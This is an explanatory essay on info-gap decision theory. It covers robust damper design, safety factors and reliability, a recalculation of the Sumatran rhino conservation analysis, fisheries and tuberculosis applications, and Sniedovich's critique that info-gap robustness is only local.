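In a recent application, *Robust design of tuned viscous mass dampers for wind-induced vibration control* (Li, Huang and Geng, 2026), dampers were designed to reduce the sway of a 76-storey, 306-metre building. Such a damper works well only if its natural frequency suits the building. That frequency depends on the square root of the ratio of the damper's stiffness to its inertance (its resistance to being accelerated, which acts like extra mass). If manufacturing errors make both properties 20 per cent too high, the frequency is unchanged, but if the stiffness is 20 per cent too high and the inertance 20 per cent too low, the frequency is 22 per cent too high. Li and colleagues call this combination of opposite errors the "dangerous diagonal".

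The team had no statistics on manufacturing errors at the design stage, so it used an info-gap model. The critical requirement combined an international comfort standard for the people in the building with a 30 per cent limit on how far the damper's performance could deteriorate. The robust design kept the building comfortable for opposite errors of up to 23.44 per cent. The researchers then added 50 years of ageing and the effects of temperature to the manufacturing errors. With these included, the robust design reduced vibration by 51.7 per cent, compared with 36.7 per cent for the conventional design, which was optimised for the nominal values.

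In 500 random trials, the number of failures fell from 19 (3.8 per cent) to 6 (1.2 per cent). These rates are weaker evidence than the tolerance, because random trials need a probability distribution for the errors, which the designers lacked. The physical tests matter more. The team put a 1:350 model of the building in a wind tunnel and tried 620 combinations of badly tuned dampers. The tests confirmed that opposite errors were the dangerous ones, and the robust design stayed within the comfort limit where the conventional one exceeded it. This is a useful check on the calculation, because the team had searched for the worst case with a fast approximation of its full simulation.

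Robustness analysis can also show that a more robust design is not worth the extra material. In another 2016 study listed by Technion, François Hemez and Kendra Van Buren compared two designs for a mechanical latch in a consumer electronics product. The alternative design was 10 per cent more robust but needed 44 per cent more material, and they rejected it.

### Probabilities and failure records

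In reliability-based design, engineers who trust their distributions derive the safety factor from the chance of failure they are willing to accept. Elishakoff's 2001 report, written for NASA, gives formulas for doing so. For a part of known strength under a normally distributed load, the ratio of strength to average load must be

s = 1 + vz,

where v is the standard deviation of the load divided by its mean, and z is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the required reliability.

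The table below uses Elishakoff's formulas for a load with a normal distribution and a load with an extreme-value distribution, which engineers often use for the strongest wind or highest wave in a year. Both loads have the same mean and a standard deviation of 10 per cent of that mean. The report labels the second distribution Weibull and prints slightly higher safety factors than its formula gives.

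| Accepted chance of failure | Factor needed, normal load | Factor needed, extreme-value load |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.31 | 1.49 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.48 | 2.03 |

If one failure in ten is acceptable, the choice of distribution makes no difference to the load a part must tolerate. At one in a million, the part must tolerate a load 48 per cent or 103 per cent above average, depending on the distribution. Engineers usually need the figures for the low failure rates at the bottom of the table. Info-gap analysis does not require the tails of the distribution, but it cannot be used to estimate how often a part with a robustness of 0.5 will fail.

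Elishakoff has long recommended using convex models alongside probability when information is limited, as in *Essay on reliability index, probabilistic interpretation of safety factor* (1991). These models are the sets of possible loads or shapes from which info-gap theory grew. *Safety factor and the non-deterministic approaches* (1999) uses them to reinterpret the safety factor. In the simplest case, if the load cannot exceed its estimate by more than 30 per cent, the part needs a factor of 1.3. Info-gap analysis starts from the part's capacity and calculates how large the set of loads can be before the part could fail, which is useful when no one is confident in the 30 per cent limit.

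An analysis can also combine info-gap and probabilistic methods. Ajenjo, Ardillon and colleagues (2021), in *An Info-gap Framework for Comparing Epistemic Uncertainty Models*, point out that a full reliability calculation needs the distribution of every input and the way the inputs depend on one another, which engineers often lack. They keep distributions for well-understood inputs and give poorly understood ones ranges that widen as α grows. The analyst calculates the highest possible chance of failure at each α, and the robustness is the largest α at which that chance is still acceptable. The group, which included engineers from the French power company EDF, tested this only on two simple problems. In a review that Technion quotes, Emil Simiu of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology called the approach in Ben-Haim's 1996 book on reliability "a possibly useful complementary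 tool" for selected problems.

Most customary factors come from neither method. Engineers settled on them because structures built with them rarely failed. By 1932, for example, there was evidence that the parts of successful aeroplanes did not yield in service. The usual aluminium alloy broke at 1.5 times the stress at which it yielded, and 1.5 became the accepted safety factor against breaking.

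In *Effects of Error, Variability, Testing and Safety Factors on Aircraft Safety*, Acar, Kale and Haftka used a simple model to estimate that a safety factor of 1.5 alone corresponds to a failure probability of between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. Adding certification tests and cautious assumptions about material strength, both standard precautions, brought the calculated probability down to about 1 in 10 million. Real airliners are safer still, which the researchers think may be because loads are estimated cautiously and structures can survive the loss of a part. The good record of aircraft therefore supports the whole set of precautions, and an engineer who used only the factor of 1.5 for a new kind of machine would be adopting a small part of what made aircraft safe.

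### Choosing a margin without a failure record

When there is no record of failures, engineers can still look for evidence about the size of the errors. For Li and colleagues' dampers, measuring a batch from the factory would show whether a tolerance of 23.44 per cent is enough, without waiting for a building to sway too much. In a 2016 study of detecting damage in a frame from its vibrations, Van Buren and colleagues used laboratory experiments to decide how large the set of possible errors should be.

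Testing the whole structure helps with a different problem, possible errors in the theory behind the design. Acar and colleagues found that certification tests do the most good when safety factors are low and most of the uncertainty comes from systematic errors instead of variation between copies. This makes sense because a mistake in the stress calculation affects every aircraft of that type, so testing one can expose it. A weak batch of metal affects only some of them, and a test on a good one will not reveal it. A new technology is likely to have many systematic errors, so a few severe tests may be worth more than a larger factor, although they can only expose failures that the test conditions provoke.

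Engineers can also base their standard on a safety factor that is already accepted. Elishakoff complains that designers assign a separate factor to each way a part can fail, without relating them, so a part may be too strong in one respect and too weak in another. He proposes calculating the reliability that one accepted factor provides and requiring the same reliability for the other kinds of failure. *Reliability based bridging of the gap between system's safety factors* (Verhaeghe and Elishakoff, 2013) derives such links between the factors for yielding, buckling and excessive movement in three engineering examples.

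An info-gap analyst could do something similar by calculating the robustness of an established design and requiring at least as much from a new one. The comparison is fair only if the estimates behind the two designs are about equally good. An established bridge may tolerate a 50 per cent error in traffic loads that engineers have measured for decades, but the same tolerance is much less reassuring for a load that somebody has estimated once.

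Comparing costs narrows the choice further. Hemez and Van Buren could reject the stronger latch because it offered little robustness for the amount of material it used, but that comparison did not show that the cheaper latch was robust enough.

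## Conservation decisions: the Sumatran rhino and later uses

Conservation is an obvious field for info-gap theory because people trying to save an endangered species have few data and usually only one attempt. They usually can't test a plan first, the way an engineer can test a damper in a wind tunnel. Regan, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2005) applied the theory to the Sumatran rhinoceros in *Robust Decision-Making under Severe Uncertainty for Conservation Management*.

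By the mid-1980s the Sumatran rhino survived only in small, scattered groups in South-East Asia. Maguire, Seal and Brussard (1987), in *Managing critically endangered species*, used a decision tree to compare ways of saving it and found that captive breeding had the highest expected value. Regan and colleagues wanted to know whether captive breeding would still have the highest expected value if the numbers in such an analysis were wrong.

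### Three options and four causes of decline

The example is a simplified version of the earlier analysis. The manager can move wild rhinos to another habitat (translocation), create a new reserve, or breed rhinos in captivity. The species is declining for one of four reasons. One is demographic accidents, which are chance events, such as a run of male births, that can wipe out a small group. The utility of an option is the probability that the population survives the next 30 years.

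| Cause of decline | Probability of cause | Translocation | New reserve | Captive breeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poaching | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Loss of habitat | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Demographic accidents | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Disease | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Expected utility | | 0.095 | 0.14 | 0.195 |

The expected utility is the sum of the survival chances, each multiplied by the probability of the corresponding cause. For captive breeding, this is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.195. On the best estimates, captive breeding gives the rhinos a 19.5 per cent chance of surviving for 30 years, compared with 14 per cent for the reserve and 9.5 per cent for translocation.

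Regan and colleagues based the probabilities on their reading of the literature and made up the utilities for illustration, so none of these numbers is a measurement. They also assumed that only one cause was at work, although they thought all four were most likely acting at once.

### Recalculating the robustness

The info-gap model allows every number in the table to be wrong by up to a fraction α of its nominal value. No number can go below 0 or above 1, and the four probabilities must still add up to 1.

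In the worst case at a given α, each utility falls to (1 − α) times its nominal value, and the probabilities shift as far as possible towards the cause under which the option does worst. For all three options, that cause is demographic accidents, and its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.5(1 + α). The other three probabilities also add up to 0.5, so each falls by the fraction α to keep the total at 1.

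In the expected utility of captive breeding, demographic accidents contribute 0.005 and the other causes 0.19. The utility that captive breeding guarantees at α is therefore

(1 − α)[0.19(1 − α) + 0.005(1 + α)] = (1 − α)(0.195 − 0.185α).

The same steps give a guaranteed utility of (1 − α)(0.14 − 0.05α) for the reserve and (1 − α)(0.095 − 0.045α) for translocation. At α = 0.2, the probability of demographic accidents is 0.6, and the guaranteed utilities are 0.126 for captive breeding, 0.104 for the reserve and 0.069 for translocation.

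The reserve overtakes captive breeding when 0.14 − 0.05α equals 0.195 − 0.185α, at α ≈ 0.41. Translocation overtakes it at α ≈ 0.71. Regan and colleagues report much earlier crossings, at about 0.15 and 0.4, which do not follow from their printed table and equations. Dropping the condition that the probabilities add up to 1 would not explain the difference, because every option's utility would then shrink by the same factor, (1 − α)², and the curves would never cross. The published graph may come from slightly different inputs, but readers cannot tell from the article.

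Solving for α, as in the bakery example, gives the robustness of the three options:

| Required chance of survival | Translocation | New reserve | Captive breeding | Most robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | Captive breeding |
| 12% | 0 | 0.11 | 0.22 | Captive breeding |
| 7% | 0.19 | 0.413 | 0.411 | Reserve, barely |
| 5% | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.51 | Reserve |

Regan and colleagues discuss requirements of 12 and 7 per cent, and the option they choose at each is also the more robust one in the recalculation. At 12 per cent they choose captive breeding but warn that its robustness is low. At 7 per cent they choose the reserve and give its robustness as about 0.34. The corrected figure is higher, but it exceeds the figure for captive breeding by only 0.002, which is too small a difference to justify choosing one conservation programme over the other.

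The correction matters more for the general advice. Regan and colleagues found the reserve preferable over most of the range of uncertainty. On the recalculated curves, the reserve is more robust only if the manager will accept a survival chance below about 7.1 per cent. A manager who requires a higher chance has no reason to abandon captive breeding, which has both the best predicted outcome and the greatest robustness.

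### What makes the ranking change

Errors in the utilities cannot change the ranking in this model, because they reduce all three options by the same factor. The reversal comes entirely from the probability that demographic accidents are the main problem. If they are, the reserve gives the rhinos a 9 per cent chance and captive breeding only 1 per cent, so captive breeding loses its lead when that probability passes about 0.70. A manager may find this threshold more useful than a value of α, because a biologist can at least argue about whether the probability is that high.

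The result also depends on treating the utilities of all three options as equally uncertain, and there was reason to be more doubtful about captive breeding. Payne, Dixon and colleagues (2025), in *The Sumatran Rhinoceros*, recount that zoos in Bogor, Basel and Copenhagen each received one female after an expedition in 1959, and that two of the three were dead by 1961. If the utilities of captive breeding could be wrong by twice the fraction allowed for the other options, the reserve would overtake it at α ≈ 0.17 and would be more robust for any requirement below about 11 per cent. The advice would therefore change for every requirement between 7 and 11 per cent.

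The result of a later land-use analysis by Chisholm and Wintle (2012), summarised in Technion's *Ecological and Environmental Economics*, depended on a similar judgement. A landowner could conserve native vegetation or plant exotic timber, and the returns depended on the future prices of carbon and water. When the two prices were equally uncertain in relative terms, conservation was more robust for high required returns and the plantation was more robust for low ones. When the carbon price was much more uncertain than the water price, conservation became more robust. Chisholm and Wintle advised ecologists to use everything they know about the relative uncertainties, or at least to justify treating them as equal.

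### What happened to the rhinos

Regan and colleagues introduce their example by noting that captive breeding failed to increase the Sumatran rhino population. This failure does not show that a robustness analysis would have prevented a mistake.

The programme went badly. According to Payne and colleagues, participants at a meeting in Singapore in October 1984 agreed to capture only "doomed" rhinos, meaning those with little prospect of helping the species survive in the wild. Over the next decade or so, teams caught about 40, many of them too old, injured or infertile to breed without help. Several zoos fed them mainly on fruit, vegetables, hay and livestock pellets, and most of the animals on this diet died within a few years. Only one pair produced young. Their first calf was born in Cincinnati in 2001, after the mother had at least five miscarriages and keepers gave her a synthetic hormone.

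But the failure is weak evidence against the original decision, and even weaker evidence for info-gap theory. On the best estimates in the table, captive breeding had about an 80 per cent chance of failing and the reserve 86 per cent, so a manager should have expected either option to fail even if every number was right.

Nobody knows how the rhinos would have fared in a new reserve, but it might have failed too. Payne and colleagues judge that all but one of the wild groups present in 1984 are now gone or no longer viable. WWF's *Critically endangered Sumatran rhinoceros* (2025) describes the species as extinct in most places where it once lived on Sumatra, including large protected areas. Payne and colleagues doubt that protected areas necessarily suit the species, because breeding groups seem to need natural mineral sources that most of the forest lacks.

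The Singapore meeting took place three years before Maguire and colleagues published their analysis, so the captures were not a clean test of its advice. (Ulysses Seal, one of the three authors, took the minutes.) Regan and colleagues already knew that the programme had disappointed when they chose their utilities. That knowledge may have influenced numbers such as the 1 per cent chance for captive breeding under demographic accidents, on which the reversal depends. On the corrected figures, info-gap analysis would also have favoured captive breeding for anyone who required a survival chance above 7.1 per cent.

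Whether the programme failed also depends on the measure and the date. In *Helping a Species Go Extinct* (1995), Rabinowitz complained that much of the money for the species had gone to new technologies or politically expedient strategies. As late as 2011, Mongabay's *How do we save the Sumatran rhino* called the breeding effort "little short of a disaster". By 2018, when Mongabay published *The rhino reckoning*, there had been five captive births, and conservation groups were planning to capture more wild rhinos. Rabinowitz still thought the early programme misguided but had come to see captive breeding as necessary. The utilities in the table measure survival for 30 years, not growth in numbers. By that measure, the programme arguably succeeded, since there were still rhinos in captivity in 2018, 34 years after the Singapore meeting.

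Regan and colleagues list several possible reasons for the failure. The analysis may have left out a relevant cause, the causes may have overlapped or changed over time, the numbers may have been wrong, or the rhinos may have been unlucky. Their info-gap model covers only wrong numbers. An unsuitable zoo diet is not among the four causes of decline, and it enters the analysis only as an error in the utilities of captive breeding. Since the model gives every option's utilities the same fractional error, it cannot represent an error that affects zoos but not reserves.

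The list of options may have mattered more than the ranking. Regan and colleagues point out that none of the three meets a requirement of 28 per cent, and that a manager who wants that much must lower the requirement or find another option. One possibility is to combine a reserve with a breeding programme. If there were enough animals and money for both, and the two succeeded or failed independently whatever the cause of decline, the table's figures would give about a 30 per cent chance that at least one population survived. In practice, with so few rhinos, the two programmes would have competed for animals. Even so, Terri Roth, who made the Cincinnati programme work, told Mongabay in 2018 that the species needed multiple strategies and that she was not ready to give up on the wild populations.

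### Rivers, owls and invasive species

In some later applications, the robustness analysis barely changed the ranking of strategies. Technion summarises one by Arnold and colleagues (2014) on the Kuiseb River in Namibia, where people and plants compete for water from unpredictable floods. The researchers varied the flood pattern in a model of the river and compared how well management strategies supplied water and kept plant species alive. Greater uncertainty made both goals harder to guarantee but hardly changed how the strategies ranked on each. The best strategy limited the growth of the strongest plant competitor, which left more groundwater for the other plants and barely reduced the supply for people. Managers of such a river can adopt that strategy without settling how uncertain the floods are.

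Post van der Burg and colleagues (2014), whose work Technion also summarises, found that the best strategy for managing burrowing owls in Nebraska depended on the budget. One strategy aimed for the most owls and the other for the most owls per dollar. With enough money to manage every site, the first was best and remained robust when the owls' response was uncertain. When the budget was below about half that amount, the cost-efficient strategy was better. Cutting the budget also created a slight conflict between predicted performance and robustness.

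A manager who finds no sign of an invasive weed must decide how long to keep looking, without knowing how likely it is that the weed is still there. Stopping too soon risks an expensive outbreak, but each extra survey costs money. Moshe Sniedovich's *Review 13* reproduces the abstract of an info-gap study of this decision. The study's rule of thumb is to carry out at least as many surveys as would minimise the total expected cost. Unusually for an info-gap result, the rule holds whatever nominal estimate the manager starts from, so it is easier to defend when the estimate is poor.

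McCarthy's 2014 review, *Contending with uncertainty in conservation management decisions*, uses a simpler calculation to show why a requirement can sometimes replace a probability. Suppose that removing a weed takes 3 hours if a search finds it and 10 hours if it escapes, and that the manager wants to spend no more than 6 hours in total, including the search. The manager should search for 3 hours, which leaves just enough time to remove the weed if it is found. A shorter search would only make the weed more likely to escape. The answer does not depend on how likely the weed is to be present or how easy it is to spot. McCarthy adds a warning that also applies to info-gap analysis. Few managers are perfectly content at 6 hours and equally unhappy with any higher total, so a sharp limit replaces uncertainty about probabilities with uncertainty about where to set the limit.

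Technion's list of ecological applications extends to a 2024 comparison of diverse forests and single-species plantations for storing carbon when fire is a risk. In *Managing uncertainty in movement knowledge for environmental decisions*, Smith, Kujala and colleagues (2018) suggest that managers first check whether the unknown affects the decision, and then whether they have time to learn more about it. Info-gap analysis is for cases in which the unknown matters and the manager has to act without resolving it. Their example is the spacing of marine reserves when nobody knows how far most larvae drift.

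### Fishing in the English Channel

Gasche, Mahévas and Marchal (2013), in *Supporting Fisheries Management by Means of Complex Models*, set out to apply info-gap theory to sole and plaice in the eastern English Channel but ended up changing the method. Their computer model simulates fish populations and fishing fleets month by month from 2008 to 2017. Each year a rule sets catch limits that bring fishing, over five years, towards the level that gives the largest sustainable catch. The limits can change by no more than 15 per cent a year. If more fish die of natural causes than biologists think, the biologists will attribute too many deaths to fishing, and the rule will not work as planned.

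Gasche and colleagues decided not to search outwards from the best estimates, partly because of Sniedovich's objection that such a search is local, and partly because the best estimates in fisheries often imply that the stock will miss its target or only just meet it. The robustness is then zero or very small, even if the policy would work for many other plausible values. For example, a catch rule that narrowly fails at the estimated death rate has zero robustness, even if it would succeed at every lower rate.

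They instead chose a wide range for each parameter in advance, ran the model for many combinations, and separated the runs that met the targets from those that did not. They then used a classification tree, which splits data by a series of yes-or-no questions, to identify the catch rules and biological conditions that led to success. In effect, they mapped the success set (all the values for which a policy meets its requirement) within the chosen limits. They found catch rules that could reach the official targets and tolerate more uncertainty about the ecosystem.

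Gasche and colleagues had to choose a limit on how wrong the estimate of each parameter might be, which info-gap analysis does not require. A policy that succeeds throughout the chosen range could still fail just outside it. Biologists can probably choose sensible limits for fish stocks with decades of survey data, but this would have been much harder for the rhinos.

### Tuberculosis and HIV

Ben-Haim, Dacso and Zetola (2012) describe *Info-gap management of public health Policy for TB* as the first application of info-gap theory to public health. HIV infection makes people more likely to develop tuberculosis, so models from before the HIV epidemic are unreliable guides to policy. The researchers used a standard model that follows people as they become infected, fall ill, recover and relapse. A policy was a set of rates that health services can influence, such as how quickly they diagnose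 cases and how many they cure. A policy met the requirement if the number of tuberculosis cases after a given time, usually ten years, did not exceed a set limit.

In the baseline example, cases start at about 4.2 per cent of the population and are predicted to fall to 2.1 per cent after ten years. If a health ministry promised exactly 2.1 per cent, that target would have no robustness, like any target set equal to the prediction.

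In some settings, a more aggressive policy had a better predicted outcome but tolerated less error in the model. A later target date could have the same effect, because the model predicts fewer cases after more years of treatment, but errors have longer to build up.

Ben-Haim and colleagues avoided one weakness of the rhino example by giving each of seven uncertain parameters its own scale of error, typically half the width of a published range. For the rate of slow relapse, the estimate is 0.001 and the scale is 0.0005, so an α of 1 allows a rate of up to 0.0015, the top of the published range. This gives a robustness of 1 a practical meaning, but the scales are not consistent. For the rate of HIV infection, the estimate is 0.075 and the scale is 0.2, so an α of 1 allows a rate of only 0.275. The published range is 0.011 to 0.95, and α would have to be about 4.4 to reach the top of it. A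 policy with a robustness of 1 could therefore cope with the highest published relapse rate but might fail well before the highest published rate of HIV infection.

The analysis also did not consider possible errors in the structure of the model, such as a missing route of infection. The researchers acknowledged that this kind of uncertainty is significant for HIV, but they concentrated on parameters, partly to keep a first application simple.

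### Checking the advice against outcomes

None of these studies compares info-gap advice with what later happened, and no published study seems to. In a 2014 review of probabilistic and non-probabilistic methods for conservation decisions, McCarthy concluded that the methods must help if the underlying models are close enough to reality, but that nobody had yet examined whether they are. The simulations and worked examples show what follows from a model's assumptions, not whether managers who follow the advice save more species or prevent more disease than managers who act on the best prediction.

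A fair test would need many similar decisions with known results, such as attempts to eradicate weeds at hundreds of sites. Researchers would set the estimates and requirements using only what managers knew at the time, rank the options by robustness and by predicted outcome, and then see which ranking's first choice had met the requirement more often. Only cases where the two rankings disagree would be informative, and the Kuiseb study suggests that these may be a minority. Managers also try only one option at most sites, so the sites would have to be similar enough for the results at one to indicate what would have happened at another.

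Fisheries may be the easiest place to begin, because scientists reassess many fish stocks every year. The period that Gasche and colleagues simulated ended in 2017, so researchers can now check how wrong the estimates were and whether the catch rule in force tolerated those errors as the model predicted.

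## Does the choice of nominal estimate make the result arbitrary?

Changing the nominal estimate often changes which option an info-gap analysis ranks first. Ben-Haim accepts this, writing in a 2010 list of frequently asked questions that a new best guess will usually alter the decision. Sniedovich considers this dependence on the estimate a fatal flaw. People use info-gap theory when they have little confidence in their estimate, so it seems odd to give that estimate so much influence over their choice.

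### Sniedovich's argument

The core of the argument in Sniedovich's 2007 paper is short:

1. Under severe uncertainty, the nominal estimate may be far from the true value.
2. An option's robustness depends only on how the option performs between the estimate and the nearest failure.
3. That region may be a small part of the range of possible values.
4. The true value may therefore lie outside the region, where the top-ranked option may do worse than its rivals.

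Ben-Haim recommends info-gap theory for cases in which "our best models and data are highly uncertain", so he can hardly deny that the estimate may be far wrong. Sniedovich (2008), in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making*, compares the method to a treasure hunt across Australia. The hunter makes a wild guess and searches around Brisbane, but the treasure could just as well be in the Simpson Desert or the middle of Melbourne.

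Sniedovich proves the second step as an invariance theorem. The total region is the set of all values that u could take. If the best option has a robustness of α̂, then α̂ stays the same for every total region that contains U(α̂ + ε, ũ) for some ε > 0. In the proof, the set at any horizon larger than α̂ includes at least one value at which the option fails. Because the sets are nested, every larger set includes that value too, and success at values farther out does not offset the failure. A wider total region only adds values farther out, so it cannot change α̂.

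In the bakery example, the larger oven has a robustness of 1.0 when the owner needs a profit of 5, because profit first falls below that target when demand starts to shrink. The figure is the same whether growth could be anywhere from −2 to 4 per cent or from −50 to 50 per cent, so it would not change if the owner learned that the local economy was far more volatile than anyone had thought. Sniedovich calls this kind of result absurd.

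The theorem is correct, and it makes sense if robustness is understood as the distance from the nominal estimate to the nearest value at which the decision fails. Widening the range of values under consideration does not change that distance. But that distance does not show how safe the decision would be across the whole range.

Other fields have long used the same measure as info-gap robustness under the name stability radius, the size of the smallest change in a parameter's nominal value that makes a system unstable. Sniedovich (2022), in *Review 2-2022*, collects definitions of it from numerical analysis, control engineering and optimisation, some from the early 1960s. Bingham and Ting's definition comes with the warning that the stability radius "does not explain the global stability of a system". Sniedovich (2014), in *Response to burgman and regan*, concludes that info-gap robustness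 is a reinvention of the stability radius, which is itself a simple form of maximin.

The stability radius measures local robustness, meaning robustness only in a region around one point. A control engineer has good reason to care about that region, because the nominal value is where the machine is supposed to run, and the engineer can measure it and try to keep the machine there. A guess about what is killing the Sumatran rhino doesn't give the same reason to focus on the region around it.

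### An option that works almost everywhere

The ranking can go badly wrong. In an invented example, an unknown quantity lies between 0 and 100, and the best estimate is 50. Option A works only if the true value is between 40 and 60. Option B works unless the true value is between 55 and 56.

A has a robustness of 10, because it fails just below 40 and just above 60. B has a robustness of 5, because it fails at 55. Info-gap analysis therefore ranks A first, although A works on 20 per cent of the range and B on 99 per cent.

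The ranking is also sensitive to small changes in the estimate:

| Nominal estimate | Robustness of A | Robustness of B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 35 | B |
| 45 | 5 | 10 | B |
| 50 | 10 | 5 | A |
| 57 | 3 | 1 | A |
| 70 | 0 | 14 | B |

A comes first only for estimates between 47.5 and 58. An analyst who started from 47 instead of 50 would recommend B.

Whether A is a bad choice depends on how accurate the estimate is. The two options give different results only if the true value is between 55 and 56, where A is better, or outside the range from 40 to 60, where B is better. Suppose the true value were normally distributed around 50. With a standard deviation of 4, A would fail about 1.2 per cent of the time and B 3.9 per cent, so the info-gap ranking would be right. With a standard deviation of 10, A would fail 32 per cent of the time and B only 3.4 per cent. The two failure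 rates are equal at a standard deviation of about 5.

The robustness ranking is right only when the nominal estimate is good. This supports Sniedovich's complaint that info-gap theory "cannot have it both ways". If an estimate is good enough to make the ranking reliable, the uncertainty is not severe.

Few real options fail only in a narrow band, but some do. For example, a machine may run safely at every speed except those near a resonance, where its vibrations build up. More often, performance gets steadily worse as the error grows, so there is no large area of success beyond the first failure that the analysis would leave out.

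### Splitting money between two assets

Sniedovich's own example adapts an investment problem from Ben-Haim's 2006 book. An investor puts a fraction d of the money into one asset and the rest into another. One unit of the first asset will be worth u₁ and one unit of the second u₂, and the investor needs the whole portfolio to be worth at least 10 per unit invested. The info-gap model is a circle that grows around the estimate (ũ₁, ũ₂). The robustness of a split is

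α̂(d) = [dũ₁ + (1 − d)ũ₂ − 10] / √(d² + (1 − d)²).

As with the bakery, this is the predicted margin divided by the loss per unit of error, here in the worst direction. If both assets are expected to beat the requirement, the most robust split is

d = (ũ₁ − 10) / (ũ₁ + ũ₂ − 20).

With an estimate of (16, 14), the investor should put 3/5 of the money into the first asset, which gives a robustness of 7.2. With an estimate of (20, 20), the best share is 1/2 and the robustness is 14.1. As the estimate moves in a straight line from (10, 20) to (20, 10), the recommended share in the first asset rises from 0 to 1. Sniedovich asks why anyone facing severe uncertainty should prefer the split based on one guess to the split based on another.

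But a moderately wrong estimate reduces robustness only slightly in this example. If the investor chooses the 3/5 split and the estimate should have been (20, 20), the robustness is 13.9, only 2 per cent below the best possible. An equal split does almost as well as the 3/5 split at (16, 14), with a robustness of 7.1. The choice matters more if the estimate is wrong about which asset is better. At (11, 19), the best split puts only a tenth of the money into the first asset and has a robustness of 9.1, compared with 5.8 for the 3/5 split.

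Sniedovich also points out that a circle with a radius of 7.2 covers a tiny part of the plane of possible values. The same objection would apply to a circle of any size, because the plane is infinite. The circle also leaves out most of the values at which the portfolio succeeds. The success set here is everything on one side of a straight line, which is half the plane, and the robustness is the distance from the estimate to that line.

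### Errors on different scales

The error model, like the nominal estimate, can change the ranking. In *Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory*, Hayes, Barry and colleagues (2013) reviewed how ecologists had used the method and listed four concerns, including the local nature of the analysis and its sensitivity to the initial estimate. Another, which they call "arbitrary error model parameterisation", is that analysts choose the shape and relative scale of the possible errors without much basis.

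The portfolio example shows how much this can matter. The table keeps the estimate at (16, 14) and the requirement at 10, and changes only the sets:

| Assumed errors | Best share in first asset | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Circle: equal scales, but both errors cannot reach their maximum together | 60% | 7.2 |
| Ellipse: errors in the first asset can be twice as large | 27% | 5.0 |
| Square: equal scales, and both errors can reach their maximum together | 100% | 6.0 |

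The robustness figures in different rows are not comparable because α measures something different in each. With the square, both assets lose α in the worst case, so every split loses the same amount and the investor gains nothing by diversifying. Changing the estimate from (16, 14) to (20, 20) moves the recommended share by 10 percentage points, while doubling one error scale moves it by 33 points and replacing the circle with a square moves it by 40.

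It therefore matters a great deal whether errors tend to occur together, but Hayes and colleagues found that ecologists typically ignored both dependence between parameters and structural uncertainty, which can matter just as much.

Info-gap users do not claim that their error scales are objective. *Interpreting PPV and NPV of Diagnostic Tests with Uncertain Prevalence*, which applies the method to medical testing, calls the error scale a "contextual judgment" and stresses that it is not a maximum. In its example, an expert thinks that about 15 per cent of people have a disease but that this figure could be wrong by 30 per cent or more. The scale should therefore be 0.045 (30 per cent of 0.15), but the paper prints 0.005. Using the printed figure would make every robustness value nine times as large without changing the ranking of the options, because prevalence is the only uncertain quantity.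 If the options also depended on a second uncertain quantity, the same mistake in one scale could easily reverse the ranking.

### Which errors are plausible?

The remaining concern is plausibility. An info-gap model contains no likelihoods, yet anyone who acts on the result needs some reason to think small errors deserve more attention than large ones. Hayes and colleagues object that info-gap users bring in plausibility ad hoc, although it is "incompatible with the theory's core premise". They want future users to explain why the method should give useful answers in their particular case, rather than just say it handles severe uncertainty.

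Keith Hayes had raised a similar problem in a 2011 report for an Australian risk research centre. *The CSIRO Report (Keith Hayes, 2011)*, a page on Sniedovich's website, quotes it at length. Hayes imagines two equally credible experts who give different best estimates. If the estimates lead to different recommendations, info-gap theory offers no way to choose between them.

This could easily have happened in the rhino example. Regan and colleagues put the probability that demographic accidents were the main cause of decline at 0.5. Suppose a second expert puts it at 0.65 and reduces the other three probabilities in proportion. The table shows the robustness of the two leading options, calculated with the same equations as before, for a manager who requires a 9 per cent chance of survival.

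| Probability of demographic accidents | Captive breeding | New reserve | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.28 | Captive breeding |
| 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.23 | New reserve |

Captive breeding has the better predicted outcome under both estimates. The experts' disagreement affects only the robustness ranking, and info-gap theory offers no way to settle the disagreement.

Hayes drew a milder conclusion from such cases than Sniedovich does. If robustness is low where the preferred option changes, the manager at least learns from the analysis that current knowledge is too poor to support a reliable decision. As Hayes notes, this assumes that analysts try more than one estimate.

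Sniedovich argues that info-gap theory contradicts itself because it is supposed to work without likelihoods but makes sense only if the truth is more likely to be near the estimate. An analyst can avoid the contradiction by believing that small errors are more likely than large ones without trusting any particular distribution, and calling a number the best estimate already suggests this belief. But the belief is too weak to justify the ranking. In the example of options A and B, small errors are more likely than large ones whether the standard deviation is 4 or 10, yet A is the better choice in one case and B in the other. To choose A, the analyst would need some idea of how quickly errors become less likely as they get larger.

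### Ben-Haim's replies

Ben-Haim denies that the analysis is local, because an info-gap model is a family of sets that usually grows without limit. That is true of the model, but the robustness calculation uses only part of the family. Gasche and colleagues describe the usual practice as testing values farther and farther from the reference values until one fails. For option B, the analyst would stop at 55. The invariance theorem implies that larger sets would not affect the result.

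A local analysis can still cover a large region, however. The ladder rule allows for a 300 per cent overload, which is not close to the estimate. Sniedovich is right that the method does not guarantee a large region, but analysts can judge whether the robustness they get is large.

They can also look at the whole robustness curve. A lower requirement usually moves the first failure farther out, so the curve covers more of the range than a single robustness value does. Suppose option B loses 10 dollars when it fails and option A loses 1,000. For an investor who can accept a loss of 10 dollars, B never fails and A still has a robustness of 10, so the curve correctly ranks B above A. But if both options lose 1,000 dollars when they fail, the curve does not help. Each uncertainty set contains all the smaller ones, so B's failure at 55 sets the worst case at every larger horizon, and the curve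 cannot show that B works again from 56 onwards.

Ben-Haim also replies that the analyst asks how wrong the estimate can be while the decision still gives an adequate result, rather than assuming the estimate is correct. The guarantee that robustness gives does indeed not depend on the estimate being right.

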